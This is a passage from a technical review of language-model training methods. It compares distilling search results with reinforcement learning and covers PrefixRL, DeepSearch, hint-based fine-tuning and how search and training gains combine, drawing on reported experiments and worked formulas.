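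Dropping the second term and setting $w=1$ gives rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This is stable on old data, but easy problems dominate because of the factor $p$. A problem with a 90% success rate has 90 times the weight of one with a 1% success rate. GRPO uses $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reduces the ratio to about 30. MaxRL, the algorithm in the run that Sheng and colleagues archived, uses $w = 1/p$ and gives both problems the same weight. Fine-tuning can also weight problems equally by keeping the same number of accepted attempts for each.

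They had much more success with ordinary likelihood training on every saved attempt, right or wrong, without rewards. The copy trained on the batches in their original order, with one update per batch. Its accuracy on each of four benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original run's, on average, throughout training. Likelihood training makes the copy more like the policy that generated the current batch. As the original policy improves, its attempts contain fewer mistakes, so the copy improves too.

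Training the base model on only the last batch of 4,096 attempts was often enough to bring it close to the model trained with reinforcement learning. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, the base model started 71.9 points behind, and repeated training on that batch cut the gap to 0.9 points. A much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to get equally close on school mathematics problems. In these experiments, most of the computation in reinforcement learning went into finding a better policy, and copying that policy from its attempts took little computation.

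Training on old attempts could undo the gain. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the batches got older. Shuffling the batches gave a result in between. Anthony and colleagues had found that keeping older positions helped slightly in Hex, but a search had chosen every target move in their data. A developer who trains on plain model output over several rounds should be more careful about mixing early rounds with late ones.

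### Copying a search or learning from its scores

A developer can store the whole search as a single trace, with several wrong attempts before the right one, instead of storing each attempt separately. A model trained to reproduce such traces learns to search within its own reasoning. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare this copying with training that uses a verifier's scores. They call copying "verifier-free" even if a verifier selected the traces, because the model is never given a score. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning counts as verifier-free for the same reason.

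Their reward depends on both correctness and speed. The model has a budget of $H$ tokens and earns one point for each token left when it reaches a correct solution. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 200 earns about 800 points, one at token 900 earns about 100, and a failure earns none.

The proof compares two learners that each receive $n$ examples. The copying learner gets correct traces from an expert whose distribution is close to the base model's. The scoring learner gets the base model's own attempts, with their rewards. It trains predictors of the reward and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic predictor that still fits the data.

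The result depends on two assumptions about the base model. Its traces must be *heterogeneous*, meaning that they vary a lot in how quickly they reach a solution. This hurts the copying learner, because its training data mixes fast and slow traces without indicating which are preferable. The rewards must also be *anti-concentrated*, meaning that on every problem a fixed share $c$ of attempts beats the model's average reward by a set margin. This lets the scoring learner find better-than-average attempts to learn from.

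Under these assumptions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the two learners fall short of the best expert by

$$\text{copying: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{scoring: at most } \frac{H}{c\,n}.$$

If the amount of data grows with the token budget, so that $n = H$, the copying learner's shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$ while the scoring learner's stays constant. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens makes the copying learner's shortfall ten times larger.

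The bound for copying is a worst case. Every copying method does this badly for some expert and some reward, though it may do well for others. The guarantee for the scoring learner also depends on the assumption about $c$. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, $c$ can be at most one in a million, and the guarantee becomes a million times weaker. So the theorem supports learning from scores on problems the model already solves fairly often, but gives only a weak guarantee on problems that take a long search.

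Setlur and colleagues ran actual reinforcement learning only on an artificial task, in which GPT-2 XL, a small older model, had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. Reinforcement learning outperformed copying by a margin that grew with the token budget, as the theory predicts. When they made the base model's traces more uniform, copying did better. The performance of reinforcement learning also fell at the largest budgets, probably because the network that predicted the rewards became less accurate and the policy exploited its errors.

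For mathematics, they compared two other methods because reinforcement learning with long budgets took too much compute. The first fine-tuned models on traces with a random number of wrong solutions before a right one. The second was best-of-N, in which a network trained to predict correctness chose among the attempts. On the MATH benchmark, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N matched the fine-tuned models' accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens at test time. With the token budget fixed, it needed about a sixth of the training data. Best-of-N was 2.1 points behind on the problems with the most uniform traces and 4.7 points ahead on those with the most varied.

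The mathematics experiment is therefore evidence that searching with a learned verifier can beat a model trained to imitate a search, but it can't show how reinforcement learning would have performed. It also doesn't conflict with the success of copying in the replay experiment, because Sheng and colleagues copied a policy that 1,000 steps of training with rewards had already improved.

### Learning from the search tree

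A search tree contains more information than any single trace because it records what happened after several choices at the same point. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used such trees to teach a simulated robot arm to pack several objects onto a shelf. The robot has to plan ahead because an early placement can block a later one. However, the demonstrations it started from showed only one object at a time.

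Much as in AlphaProof, a policy network proposes actions and a program tries them. Here the actions are ways to grasp and place an object, and the program is a physics simulator. The possible placements are continuous, so the search can't list them all. It allows a position with $N$ visits about $2N^{0.3}$ branches, so it tries more alternatives at the positions it visits most.

After searching from 50 training layouts, Saha and colleagues trained two networks on the trees. The value network learns to predict, for each action $i$,

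$$y_i = \frac{\text{successful endings below } i}{\text{all endings below } i}.$$

An action's training target is the fraction of endings below it that succeed, so every dead end lowers the target. If 6 of the 8 endings below a placement succeed, its target is 0.75. Actions with more endings below them get more weight in training because their estimates are more reliable.

The policy network learns from every feasible action in the tree, including those on failed branches. It suggests varied actions that the robot can carry out, and the value network ranks them. AlphaGo Zero's policy instead learned to match the move probabilities that its search produced. The next search succeeded 52.8% of the time (±38.9 points) when the policy had trained on all feasible actions and 32.3% (±24.9 points) when it had trained only on successful plans. This is weak evidence for including the failed branches,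 because the margins of error are wide and the set of all feasible actions was also larger, with 8,655 examples against 1,868.

Ordinary written mathematics has no simulator or Lean to test each step. In rStar-Math, Guan and colleagues partly made up for this by having the model write Python code with each step and discarding the steps whose code didn't run.

### Do later rounds keep paying?

Adding a second round of search and training nearly always uses more total compute than stopping after the first, so a higher score afterward doesn't show that repetition helped. A single, larger round using the same total compute might have done as well.

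Chaudhry comes closest to a fair test of repeated rounds. On the 73 selected puzzles, single-round fine-tuning sampled 192 attempts per puzzle from the base model. Three-round fine-tuning sampled 64 attempts per puzzle in each round, using the newly trained model after the first. Both used 14,016 attempts, but the three-round version trained on about 25% more tokens. The three-round version scored 70.1% and the single-round version 66.9%, a gain of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.2). On larger and longer puzzles, the gain was only 0.3 points. Chaudhry added this comparison after seeing the first test results, and it covers one small model on one kind of puzzle.

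Three rounds of fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO, which scored 77.8% on the same puzzles with somewhat more attempts. The remaining gap could be because GRPO also uses failed attempts, or because it draws fresh samples from the model 300 times. Fine-tuning in 300 very small rounds would help distinguish between these explanations.

The robot study reports larger gains from two rounds. On layouts outside the training set, the policy alone succeeded 13.3% of the time before distillation, 20.0% after the first round and 46.7% after the second. There were only 15 such layouts, so these rates correspond to 2, 3 and 7 successes.

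After each round, using the value network to pick the best of the policy's suggested actions gave a higher success rate than the policy alone, reaching 40.0% after the first round and 80.0% after the second. This is a simple form of best-of-N applied to each action, with no tree search or simulator at test time. Both networks contributed to the second-round gain. Replacing only the value network with its second-round version raised the rate from 40.0% to 66.7%, and replacing the policy as well raised it to 80.0%.

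Training also made the search more productive, raising the number of complete plans it found in 25 iterations from 3.36 to 19.96 over successive rounds. But Saha and colleagues don't compare two rounds of search and training with a single round that uses one long search by the original policy. Their search for shelf packing took 47.7 hours in total, and the second-round networks benefited from more of that time than the first-round networks did.

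Later rounds can also make a policy worse. Chew Chia and colleagues repeated best-of-N search and training on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. Two of their starting policies learned from the same number of examples. One learned from a single action per situation, as is usual in robotics, and the other from ten possible actions per situation, across fewer situations.

The policy trained on more varied data improved over the first rounds, and then its success rate fell slightly. Chew Chia and colleagues attribute the fall to imperfect copying between rounds and a loss of variety, since only the starting policy had trained on several actions per situation. The other policy succeeded more often over the rounds but unloaded hardly any more boxes per hour. Its suggestions were so similar that the search had little to choose from. Even before the repeated rounds, it did much worse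 with 100 suggestions per decision than the more varied policy did with 10. Collecting the more varied data took about 30 times as much compute.

Some developers of large models run a round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes one such sequence. After the first stage, the developers sampled four attempts at each question in a large pool and applied their three filters, which left about a million traces. They then went back to the pre-trained model and trained it on these traces, together with examples that had answers but no reasoning. They thought that continuing from the reinforcement-learned model would have kept its narrow range of outputs. The replay experiments make this restart plausible, since a fresh model in those experiments also recovered the gains of reinforcement learning by training only on the attempts that reinforcement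 learning had produced.

For the second stage, they trained two copies of the resulting model, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing to an object, and the other on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They then merged the copies' weights. The report describes a single cycle as sufficient but gives no results for a second one.

DeepSeek had used a similar sequence for R1. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, it collected about 600,000 accepted reasoning traces, added about 200,000 other examples, retrained its base model on both, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Neither company reports how its results compare with spending the same compute on a longer first stage. Tencent's million accepted traces required at least a million attempts, enough to fill 62,500 GRPO groups of 16.

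## Can search help with problems on which training gets no signal?

Reinforcement learning stalls on a problem where every attempt fails. If all 16 attempts in a GRPO group earn 0, none is better than the average, so every advantage is zero. A search, however, can continue until an attempt passes the check. Several research groups have therefore tried to use solutions found by search to get training started on such problems.

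### How often does a hard problem give a signal?

A group gives no signal when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. For a group of $G$ attempts with success rate $p$, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The remaining groups contain both successes and failures, and training can learn from them:

| Success rate | Useful groups, $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
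|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

At a success rate of $p = 1/1{,}000$, training with groups of 16 takes about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to produce one group that contains a success. Simple search, which samples until its first success, finds solutions about as often, since it needs $1/p = 1{,}000$ attempts on average. But GRPO uses each solution for one update and then discards it. Unless that update greatly raises the success rate, finding the next solution takes about another 1,000 attempts. A developer who stores the solution can reuse it many times.

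Groups without a signal still use compute. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) explains that many training systems discard these groups and must generate others until the batch is full. If a system keeps them, they can hinder the model's training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 mathematics problems on each of which a small model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. Because these problems gave no advantages to learn from, the penalty for drifting from the reference model was the main influence on the weights.

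*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successes and the model's relative performance at different points in training. A weaker model also fails more problems, so this correlation doesn't show that the lack of training signal from those problems caused the poor performance.

The usual remedy is to skip these problems. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, generates attempts at extra problems and keeps only the problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. Its method saves this compute by first predicting each problem's difficulty and skipping those that look too easy or too hard.

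*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on models for operations research, describes two ways to learn from a group of failures. The first replaces the average reward of 0 with a baseline of 0.1, which gives every failure a negative advantage. The model then becomes less likely to repeat those attempts, but ruling out eight wrong answers does little to locate the right one. The second adds a successful response to the group for comparison with the failures. That response has to come from somewhere else, and training on it has its own problems.

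### Why is it hard to train on a rare success?

A solution from a long search is off-policy data, meaning the current model is unlikely to write it, even if the same model found it. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried two direct ways of training on such solutions in *Reuse your FLOPs*, using one stored solution for each of 1,000 hard mathematics problems.

The first approach was to fine-tune the model on the solutions and then continue with reinforcement learning. This raised single-attempt accuracy but made the attempts too similar, and pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, dropped sharply during fine-tuning and later fell as low as 0.01. With only 1,000 solutions to train on, a model can memorize them without learning how to find them. Setlur and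 colleagues expect that a much larger set would help, but every additional solution requires another long search.

The second was to include the stored solutions in reinforcement learning, with a correction for the fact that the current model didn't write them. The standard correction multiplies the update from a trace $y$ by an *importance weight*,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the trace. Suppose the search sampled the original model $\pi_0$ until an attempt passed, and a fraction $a$ of attempts pass. Then $\mu(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)/a$ for every correct trace, and the weight becomes

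$$a \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

At the start of training, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, so the weight is $a$. A solution that took 1,000 attempts to find gets a weight of about 0.001. So the exact correction cancels most of the benefit of the search, because it weights the solution by how often the model would have found it without the search.

The weight also becomes unstable as the model changes. The ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is a product over every token in the trace. If the current model gives each token in a 10,000-token trace a probability 0.1% lower than the original did, the ratio is about 0.00005; if 0.1% higher, it is about 22,000. Developers therefore limit each token's weight separately, which keeps the numbers manageable but biases the update. When Setlur and colleagues did this, the gradients were noisy and at one point spiked, and the training reward collapsed.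 They attribute the collapse to forcing updates on text the model gave very low probability, which can also lead it to memorize the stored traces.

### Starting from part of a solution

Setlur and colleagues' own method, PrefixRL, uses the stored solution as part of the question. It places the beginning of the solution after the problem, and the current model writes the rest. The verifier checks the final answer, and training changes the probabilities of only the tokens that the model has just written. Those tokens are on-policy, so they need no importance weights. The same training run also includes the original problems without any prefix. If $y_{1:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of a stored solution and $z$ is the model's continuation, training maximizes

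$$\sum_{(x,h)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:h})}\big[r(x,\, y_{1:h}z)\big] \;+\; \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

A toy problem from their proofs shows why this can help. A model must produce a hidden string of $H$ bits and earns a reward only if every bit is right. With 20 bits, random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model given the first 19 bits succeeds half the time, so it learns the last bit quickly. It can then practice from the first 18 bits, with only the 19th left to learn, and work back to the beginning. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $H$ for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only polynomially for PrefixRL.

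The comparison assumes that someone already has the string. A model that had to guess it would need about a million attempts before it could create the first prefix. PrefixRL therefore avoids repeating the search during training, but someone still has to complete it once.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that any policy that is optimal for the combined objective is optimal for the original problems too, provided the stored solutions are correct and a single policy could produce them all. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a policy.

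In their experiments, they call a problem hard if the base model's pass@512 is about zero. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long reasoning, then selected 1,000 competition problems that it failed in all 512 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 60% chance of passing this filter, so the set can include problems that the model solves very rarely. It must include such problems, because they obtained the stored solutions by sampling the same model until it solved each problem once. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 problems with prefixes in addition to the 1,000 originals. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

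The experiments compared PrefixRL with four other methods. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. Two were the direct methods described above, importance weighting and fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The last was LUFFY, which puts one stored solution in a group with seven fresh attempts.

When Setlur and colleagues calculated PrefixRL's total compute, they included the compute used to find the solutions. They estimated that a model with $N$ parameters uses $2N$ operations to generate a token and another $6N$ to train on it. An attempt that the search discards therefore takes a quarter as much compute as an attempt of the same length that reinforcement learning generates and trains on.

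PrefixRL needed about half as much compute, including the search, as the strongest competing method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, to reach the same training reward. With equal compute, Llama's final accuracy on the original problems was more than three times as high with PrefixRL, a lead of over 45 percentage points, and Qwen's was 30 points higher. PrefixRL used less compute partly because its attempts were shorter. Three-quarters of the training problems started partway through a solution, so an average batch required less than half as many new tokens as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

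Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improved a small subset of the problems, probably those it solved early by luck. PrefixRL improved many more. It also reduced the share of original problems on which every attempt failed more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, so problems that had given no signal started to give one.

The large gains are on problems for which the model saw part of a solution during training, so memorized answers could explain some of them. Results on new problems are better evidence that the model learned something general. On the 2025 AIME, PrefixRL raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%, and with equal compute it scored 12 points higher than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On HMMT, another American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 49.4%. PrefixRL's lead on the AIME grew with more attempts, to 28 points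 at pass@64, so it hadn't made the model's attempts too similar the way fine-tuning had.

### How does practice on endings improve beginnings?

Setlur and colleagues found that training a model only on problems with solution prefixes also raised its accuracy on the same problems without them, an effect they call *back-generalization*. The model could instead have learned only what to do after a given prefix, which would help only when it happened to write that prefix itself. Improvement appeared first at prefix lengths close to those used in training and then spread to shorter ones. When training used only very long prefixes, the improvement took as many as 800 training steps to reach the original problems.

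The model doesn't seem to do this by copying the stored solution. For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training, the model steadily used it less and shifted toward an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of attempts. The same change occurred in attempts without a prefix.

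In a further experiment, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. They used one problem that asks for a sports schedule in which every team plays the same number of games, and another about friendships in which everyone has the same number of friends. Both reduce to a graph whose points all have the same number of connections. They trained a model on the sports problem with the solved friendship problem in its prompt. The model reached a pass@4 of 63% on the sports problem and 60% on the friendship problem, although it never had to solve the friendship problem during training. Training on the sports problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to only 18%. Unrelated problems brought no such benefit.

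Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model working on the end of a solution often reconsiders earlier steps. Its internal state may then resemble its state at the start of the problem, so rewarding the ending would also change how the model begins. They present this as speculation, and the experiments with individual problems cover only a few cases.

Stored solutions can also come from another model. Prefixes written by Qwen helped Llama about as much as Llama's own did, and Qwen needed less sampling to find the solutions. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less. Old searches are therefore most useful to a new model when a capable model ran them, but prefix length matters more when the two models differ. When Llama trained mainly on long prefixes from Qwen, little of the improvement carried over to the original problems, even after 800 steps.

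### Searching during training

PrefixRL takes its solutions from a finished search, while *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) runs a tree search during training. *DeepSearch* started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, after which more of the same training brought little improvement.

Each node in the tree is a partial solution. The model proposes several possible next steps and continues until it reaches final answers, which the verifier scores +1 if they are correct and −1 otherwise. The search passes these scores back along the path, giving more weight to steps near the end. Standard tree search starts at the root and chooses a branch at every level until it reaches a node to expand. DeepSearch compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once and picks the one with the highest value of

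$$0.4 \tanh(Q_{\text{parent}}) + 0.01 \sqrt{d/d_{\max}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the average score of the node's parent, $d$ is the node's depth, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest depth allowed. The search therefore favors steps that follow from successful ones, with a slight preference for longer partial solutions. On 1,200 very hard problems, this rule raised the average path score from −0.82 to −0.65 with about 10% fewer search iterations. Every path scores +1 or −1, so these averages mean that the share of successful paths rose from 9% to 17.5%.

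When the search finds no correct answer, DeepSearch trains on the wrong path with the lowest average entropy, the mistake the model made most confidently. This gave an average accuracy of 62.95%, compared with 62.09% for choosing a wrong path at random. Each step also has its own score, so even a search tree with no correct answers can produce nonzero advantages.

Running a full tree search on every problem would take too much compute, so DeepSearch concentrates on the hard ones. After each phase of training, it tests the model with four attempts per problem and keeps the problems with a success rate below 25%. If the search has already solved one of these, DeepSearch caches the solution. The next time the problem comes up, training combines the cached solution with new attempts and skips the search.

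DeepSearch puts off-policy traces back into reinforcement learning, which had gone badly in Setlur and colleagues' tests. Its traces come from a recent version of the same model, so they should be closer to what the current model would write. But the run lasted only 50 steps, too few to show whether training with this mixture stays stable over longer runs.

Wu and colleagues compared DeepSearch with longer ordinary training, using average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

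| Additional training | Steps | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

The fairest comparison is with the 325-step run, which used almost the same compute as DeepSearch and finished 1.17 points lower. Each DeepSearch training sample took about 6.6 times as much GPU time, so with similar compute, DeepSearch reached higher accuracy from far fewer samples. Wu and colleagues emphasize that DeepSearch used 5.7 times less compute than the longest run. But the longest run never reached DeepSearch's 62.95%, so this figure doesn't measure how much faster DeepSearch reached the same accuracy.

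The first version of tree search lowered accuracy from 61.70% to 60.27%, and the method beat its starting model only after several changes to how it assigns scores to steps. Wu and colleagues report results for all these versions on the same six benchmarks as the final result, so some of the 1.25-point gain over the starting model may come from design choices that happened to suit those benchmarks.

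### Using a known solution as a hint

Many competition problems come with a human-written solution, even when the model's own search finds none. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, compared ways of using these solutions to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training directly on the human text worked poorly, both before and after reinforcement learning. It worked better to show the model the first 80% of a solution's sentences as a hint and ask it to write a complete solution in its own style, starting from the beginning. PrefixRL's model instead continues the text it receives.

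With 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the model solved 68.58% without hints and 70.82% with them. It solved 5.85% of the problems only with a hint and 3.61% only without one. The 3.61% suggests that chance plays a large part in which problems get solved, since a second set of 64 attempts without hints would also have solved some problems that the first set missed. About a quarter remained unsolved either way. The model could not follow some of the solutions, and the verifier rejected some correct answers to open-ended questions.

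Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct attempts at hard problems, both with and without hints, and continued with DAPO. They compared this with starting DAPO from the original model and from a model fine-tuned only on its unaided successes. The averages over their three competition benchmarks are:

| Starting model | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2% | 55.8% |
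| Fine-tuned on unaided successes | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuned on unaided and hinted successes | 53.7% | 57.3% |

With groups of 64, fine-tuning on the model's unaided successes didn't raise the average score after reinforcement learning, but adding the hinted solutions raised it by 1.5 points. Using larger groups made more difference than either kind of fine-tuning. It didn't require more attempts per step, because Wu and colleagues cut the problems per step from 512 to 128.

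The method needs a reference solution, so it can't be the first to solve an open problem. But a solution found by a long search, rather than by a person, could serve as the hint for a later model, although Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Making the search wider

A search may also find more solutions if its attempts differ more. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests a simple way to vary them. A language model represents each input token as a vector, called an embedding. For each attempt, the method adds to the prompt a new short sequence of random vectors with the same mean and variance as the model's embeddings.

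The random vectors make the first few tokens less predictable, so attempts start differently. Their influence fades as the model generates more text. If attention were spread equally across all positions, 20 random vectors would receive 9% of it alongside 200 ordinary tokens, but 1% alongside 2,000. Raising the sampling temperature also makes attempts more varied, but it adds randomness throughout the text. In one test, a temperature of 2 changed the distribution of the first token less than half as much as the random vectors did, yet accuracy was 20.8%, compared with 73.3% for the random vectors.

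To find out whether this produces better training data, the study collected 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts. With eight new attempts at each problem, ordinary sampling found correct solutions to 23.75% of them, and sampling with random vectors found correct solutions to 49.68%.

The share of individual attempts that succeeded also rose, from 5.5% to 17.5%, so successes became more frequent as well as covering more problems. Part of the difference may be because the study picked problems on which ordinary sampling had done badly, and any sampling method with different strengths and weaknesses would tend to look better on those. The result is therefore weaker as a general comparison of the two methods, but it is still a reason to try a different sampling method where the usual one has failed.

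The study then fine-tuned the model separately on each set of correct solutions and tested it without random vectors. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 40.26% before fine-tuning, 42.11% after training on solutions from ordinary sampling, and 43.77% after training on those found with random vectors. The difference of 1.66 points is small given that the wider search solved twice as many problems. The wider search also produced about three times as much training data, with roughly 46,000 correct attempts against 15,000. An experiment with equal numbers of correct attempts would be needed to tell whether covering more hard problems improved accuracy.

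Using the random vectors during DAPO training also gave a small advantage. The best average accuracy was 54.36% with them and 53.20% without, but this compares only one run of each kind.

### How hard were the hard problems?

These four studies use very different tests for what counts as hard. The filters can be compared by asking how likely a problem with a known success rate would be to pass each one:

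| Method | Filter | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL | No success in 512 attempts | almost never | 60% |
| DeepSearch | Under 25% in 4 attempts | 66% | over 99% |
| Reference hints | Under 25% in 16 attempts | 93% | over 99% |
| Random vectors | At most 1 success in 4 attempts | 95% | over 99% |

When a model solves a problem in one of ten attempts on average, ordinary GRPO with groups of 16 gets a signal from 81% of its groups. Every filter except PrefixRL's keeps many such problems, along with some that the model almost never solves. So of the four sets of experiments, only PrefixRL's isolates problems on which ordinary training gets almost no signal.

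Even PrefixRL depends on a search that eventually succeeds. Setlur and colleagues' theory suggests that this search soon takes most of the compute. If it takes $R$ attempts to find a solution, the number of training updates needed afterward grows only with $\log R$. Going from a problem that takes 1,000 attempts to one that takes a million would double the updates but multiply the search compute by 1,000.

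## What would it mean for the two gains to add up?

A developer who has trained a model on search results can go on to search with the trained model. Training may make each new attempt more valuable, or it may only help with problems that search would have solved anyway. To find out which, an experimenter has to measure the original model and the trained model, each with and without search. Medical researchers use the same four-way design, called a factorial trial, to test two treatments at once. An invented example:

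| | One attempt | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 20% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% |

Search alone adds 10 percentage points, training alone adds 20, and both together add 40. The *interaction* is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, which here is $40 - 30 = +10$ points. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write it as

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00},$$

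where $p_{11}$ is the success rate with both treatments, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the rates with only one of them, and $p_{00}$ is the rate with neither. If the interaction is zero, the gains add up exactly. If it is positive, search helps the trained model more than it helps the original.

The sign of the interaction depends on how the experimenter measures a gain. In the example, search doubles the original model's success rate and training triples it. If these ratios multiplied, using both would give a success rate of 60%. The actual rate is 50%, so the interaction is negative on this scale. Gains can also be measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Search multiplies the original odds by 2.25, training by 3.86, and both together by 9. Since $2.25 \times 3.86 \approx 8.7$, there is almost no interaction on this scale. Walter and Belo point out that no interaction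 on one scale implies an interaction on another.

This problem is common in genetics. A gene variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimeters in men than in women because men are taller on average. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores. Taking logarithms of the measured trait removed 23% of them, and trying a range of power transformations removed 46%. But no change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction, as it would if training helped a model that gets one attempt and harmed a model that gets 64.

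The best scale depends on the question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, reports general agreement that absolute differences suit public health, but prefers a multiplicative scale for studying causes that act one after another. Similarly, percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more problems the model will solve. Counting attempts is more useful for understanding how training changes a later search.

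### If training copied search perfectly

Suppose best-of-N solves a problem with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and training copies it so well that a single attempt by the trained model succeeds just as often. That attempt fails with probability $(1-p)^N$. If the developer then searches again with $M$ independent attempts, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^{NM}$, so the search succeeds with probability

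$$1 - \big[(1-p)^N\big]^M = 1-(1-p)^{NM}.$$

The numbers of attempts multiply. Sixteen attempts by a model that has perfectly distilled best-of-16 are worth 256 by the original model. The effect on the success rate depends on where the problem started:

| One attempt, original model | Search or training alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | +19.5 points |
| 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% | +63.7 points |
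| 5% | 56.0% | nearly 100% | −7.0 points |
| 20% | 97.2% | nearly 100% | −74.4 points |

With 16 attempts in each step and a starting success rate of 1%, search and training each add about 14 points alone and 91 points together. From a starting rate of 20%, each adds 77 points alone, but together they can add at most 80. The same law produces both results. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains when the starting rate is below about 4.5%, and smaller above it. An experimenter could therefore report that search and training reinforce each other, or that they overlap, depending only on how hard the chosen problems are.

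Counting equivalent attempts avoids this. For each of the four conditions, the count is the number of attempts the original model would need to reach the same success rate. In the ideal case, the counts are 1, 16, 16 and 256 in every row of the table.

Because the law holds for each problem separately, it also holds for the average across a benchmark, so the trained model's average pass@M should equal the original model's average pass@NM. If the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, perfect distillation would shift the pass@k curve left by the same distance at every point. Experimenters can test this directly from measured curves.

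The law also covers numerical scores, such as the sum of radii in circle packing. If one attempt scores below $s$ with probability $F(s)$, the best of $N$ attempts scores below $s$ with probability $F(s)^N$. After perfect distillation and a search with $M$ attempts, that probability becomes $F(s)^{NM}$. The counterpart of pass@k for these problems is the expected best score among $K$ attempts, which Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) call max@K in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*.

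*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same multiplication to repeat distillation. If a model already produces best-of-$N$ answers, taking the best of $N$ of its answers is equivalent to best-of-$N^2$ from the original model, and $M$ rounds give best-of-$N^M$. Ten rounds of best-of-2 with perfect distillation would therefore match a single search with 1,024 attempts by the original model.

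Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on a small model that writes summaries. Runs that distilled the original model's best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 leveled off, sooner for smaller $N$. Runs that repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving when the model used for search was replaced every 1,000 steps. The scores came from a learned reward model rather than an exact verifier, and the researchers measured the average reward of single outputs. Their experiment supports multiplication across rounds of training, but they didn't test whether a further search with the trained model multiplies the gain again.

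Perfect distillation is an example of sharpening, since a problem with $p = 0$ stays at 0 however large $N$ and $M$ are. Training can do better than perfect distillation, because a model that learns a general technique from some problems may improve on others by more than a factor of $N$. It can also do much worse, even when it raises accuracy.

### How can training make search less useful?

Suppose the original model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 10% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to 0. Average success with one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But 64 attempts by the original model would solve each problem with probability 99.9%, while the trained model now solves A almost every time and B never, for an average of 50%:

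| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

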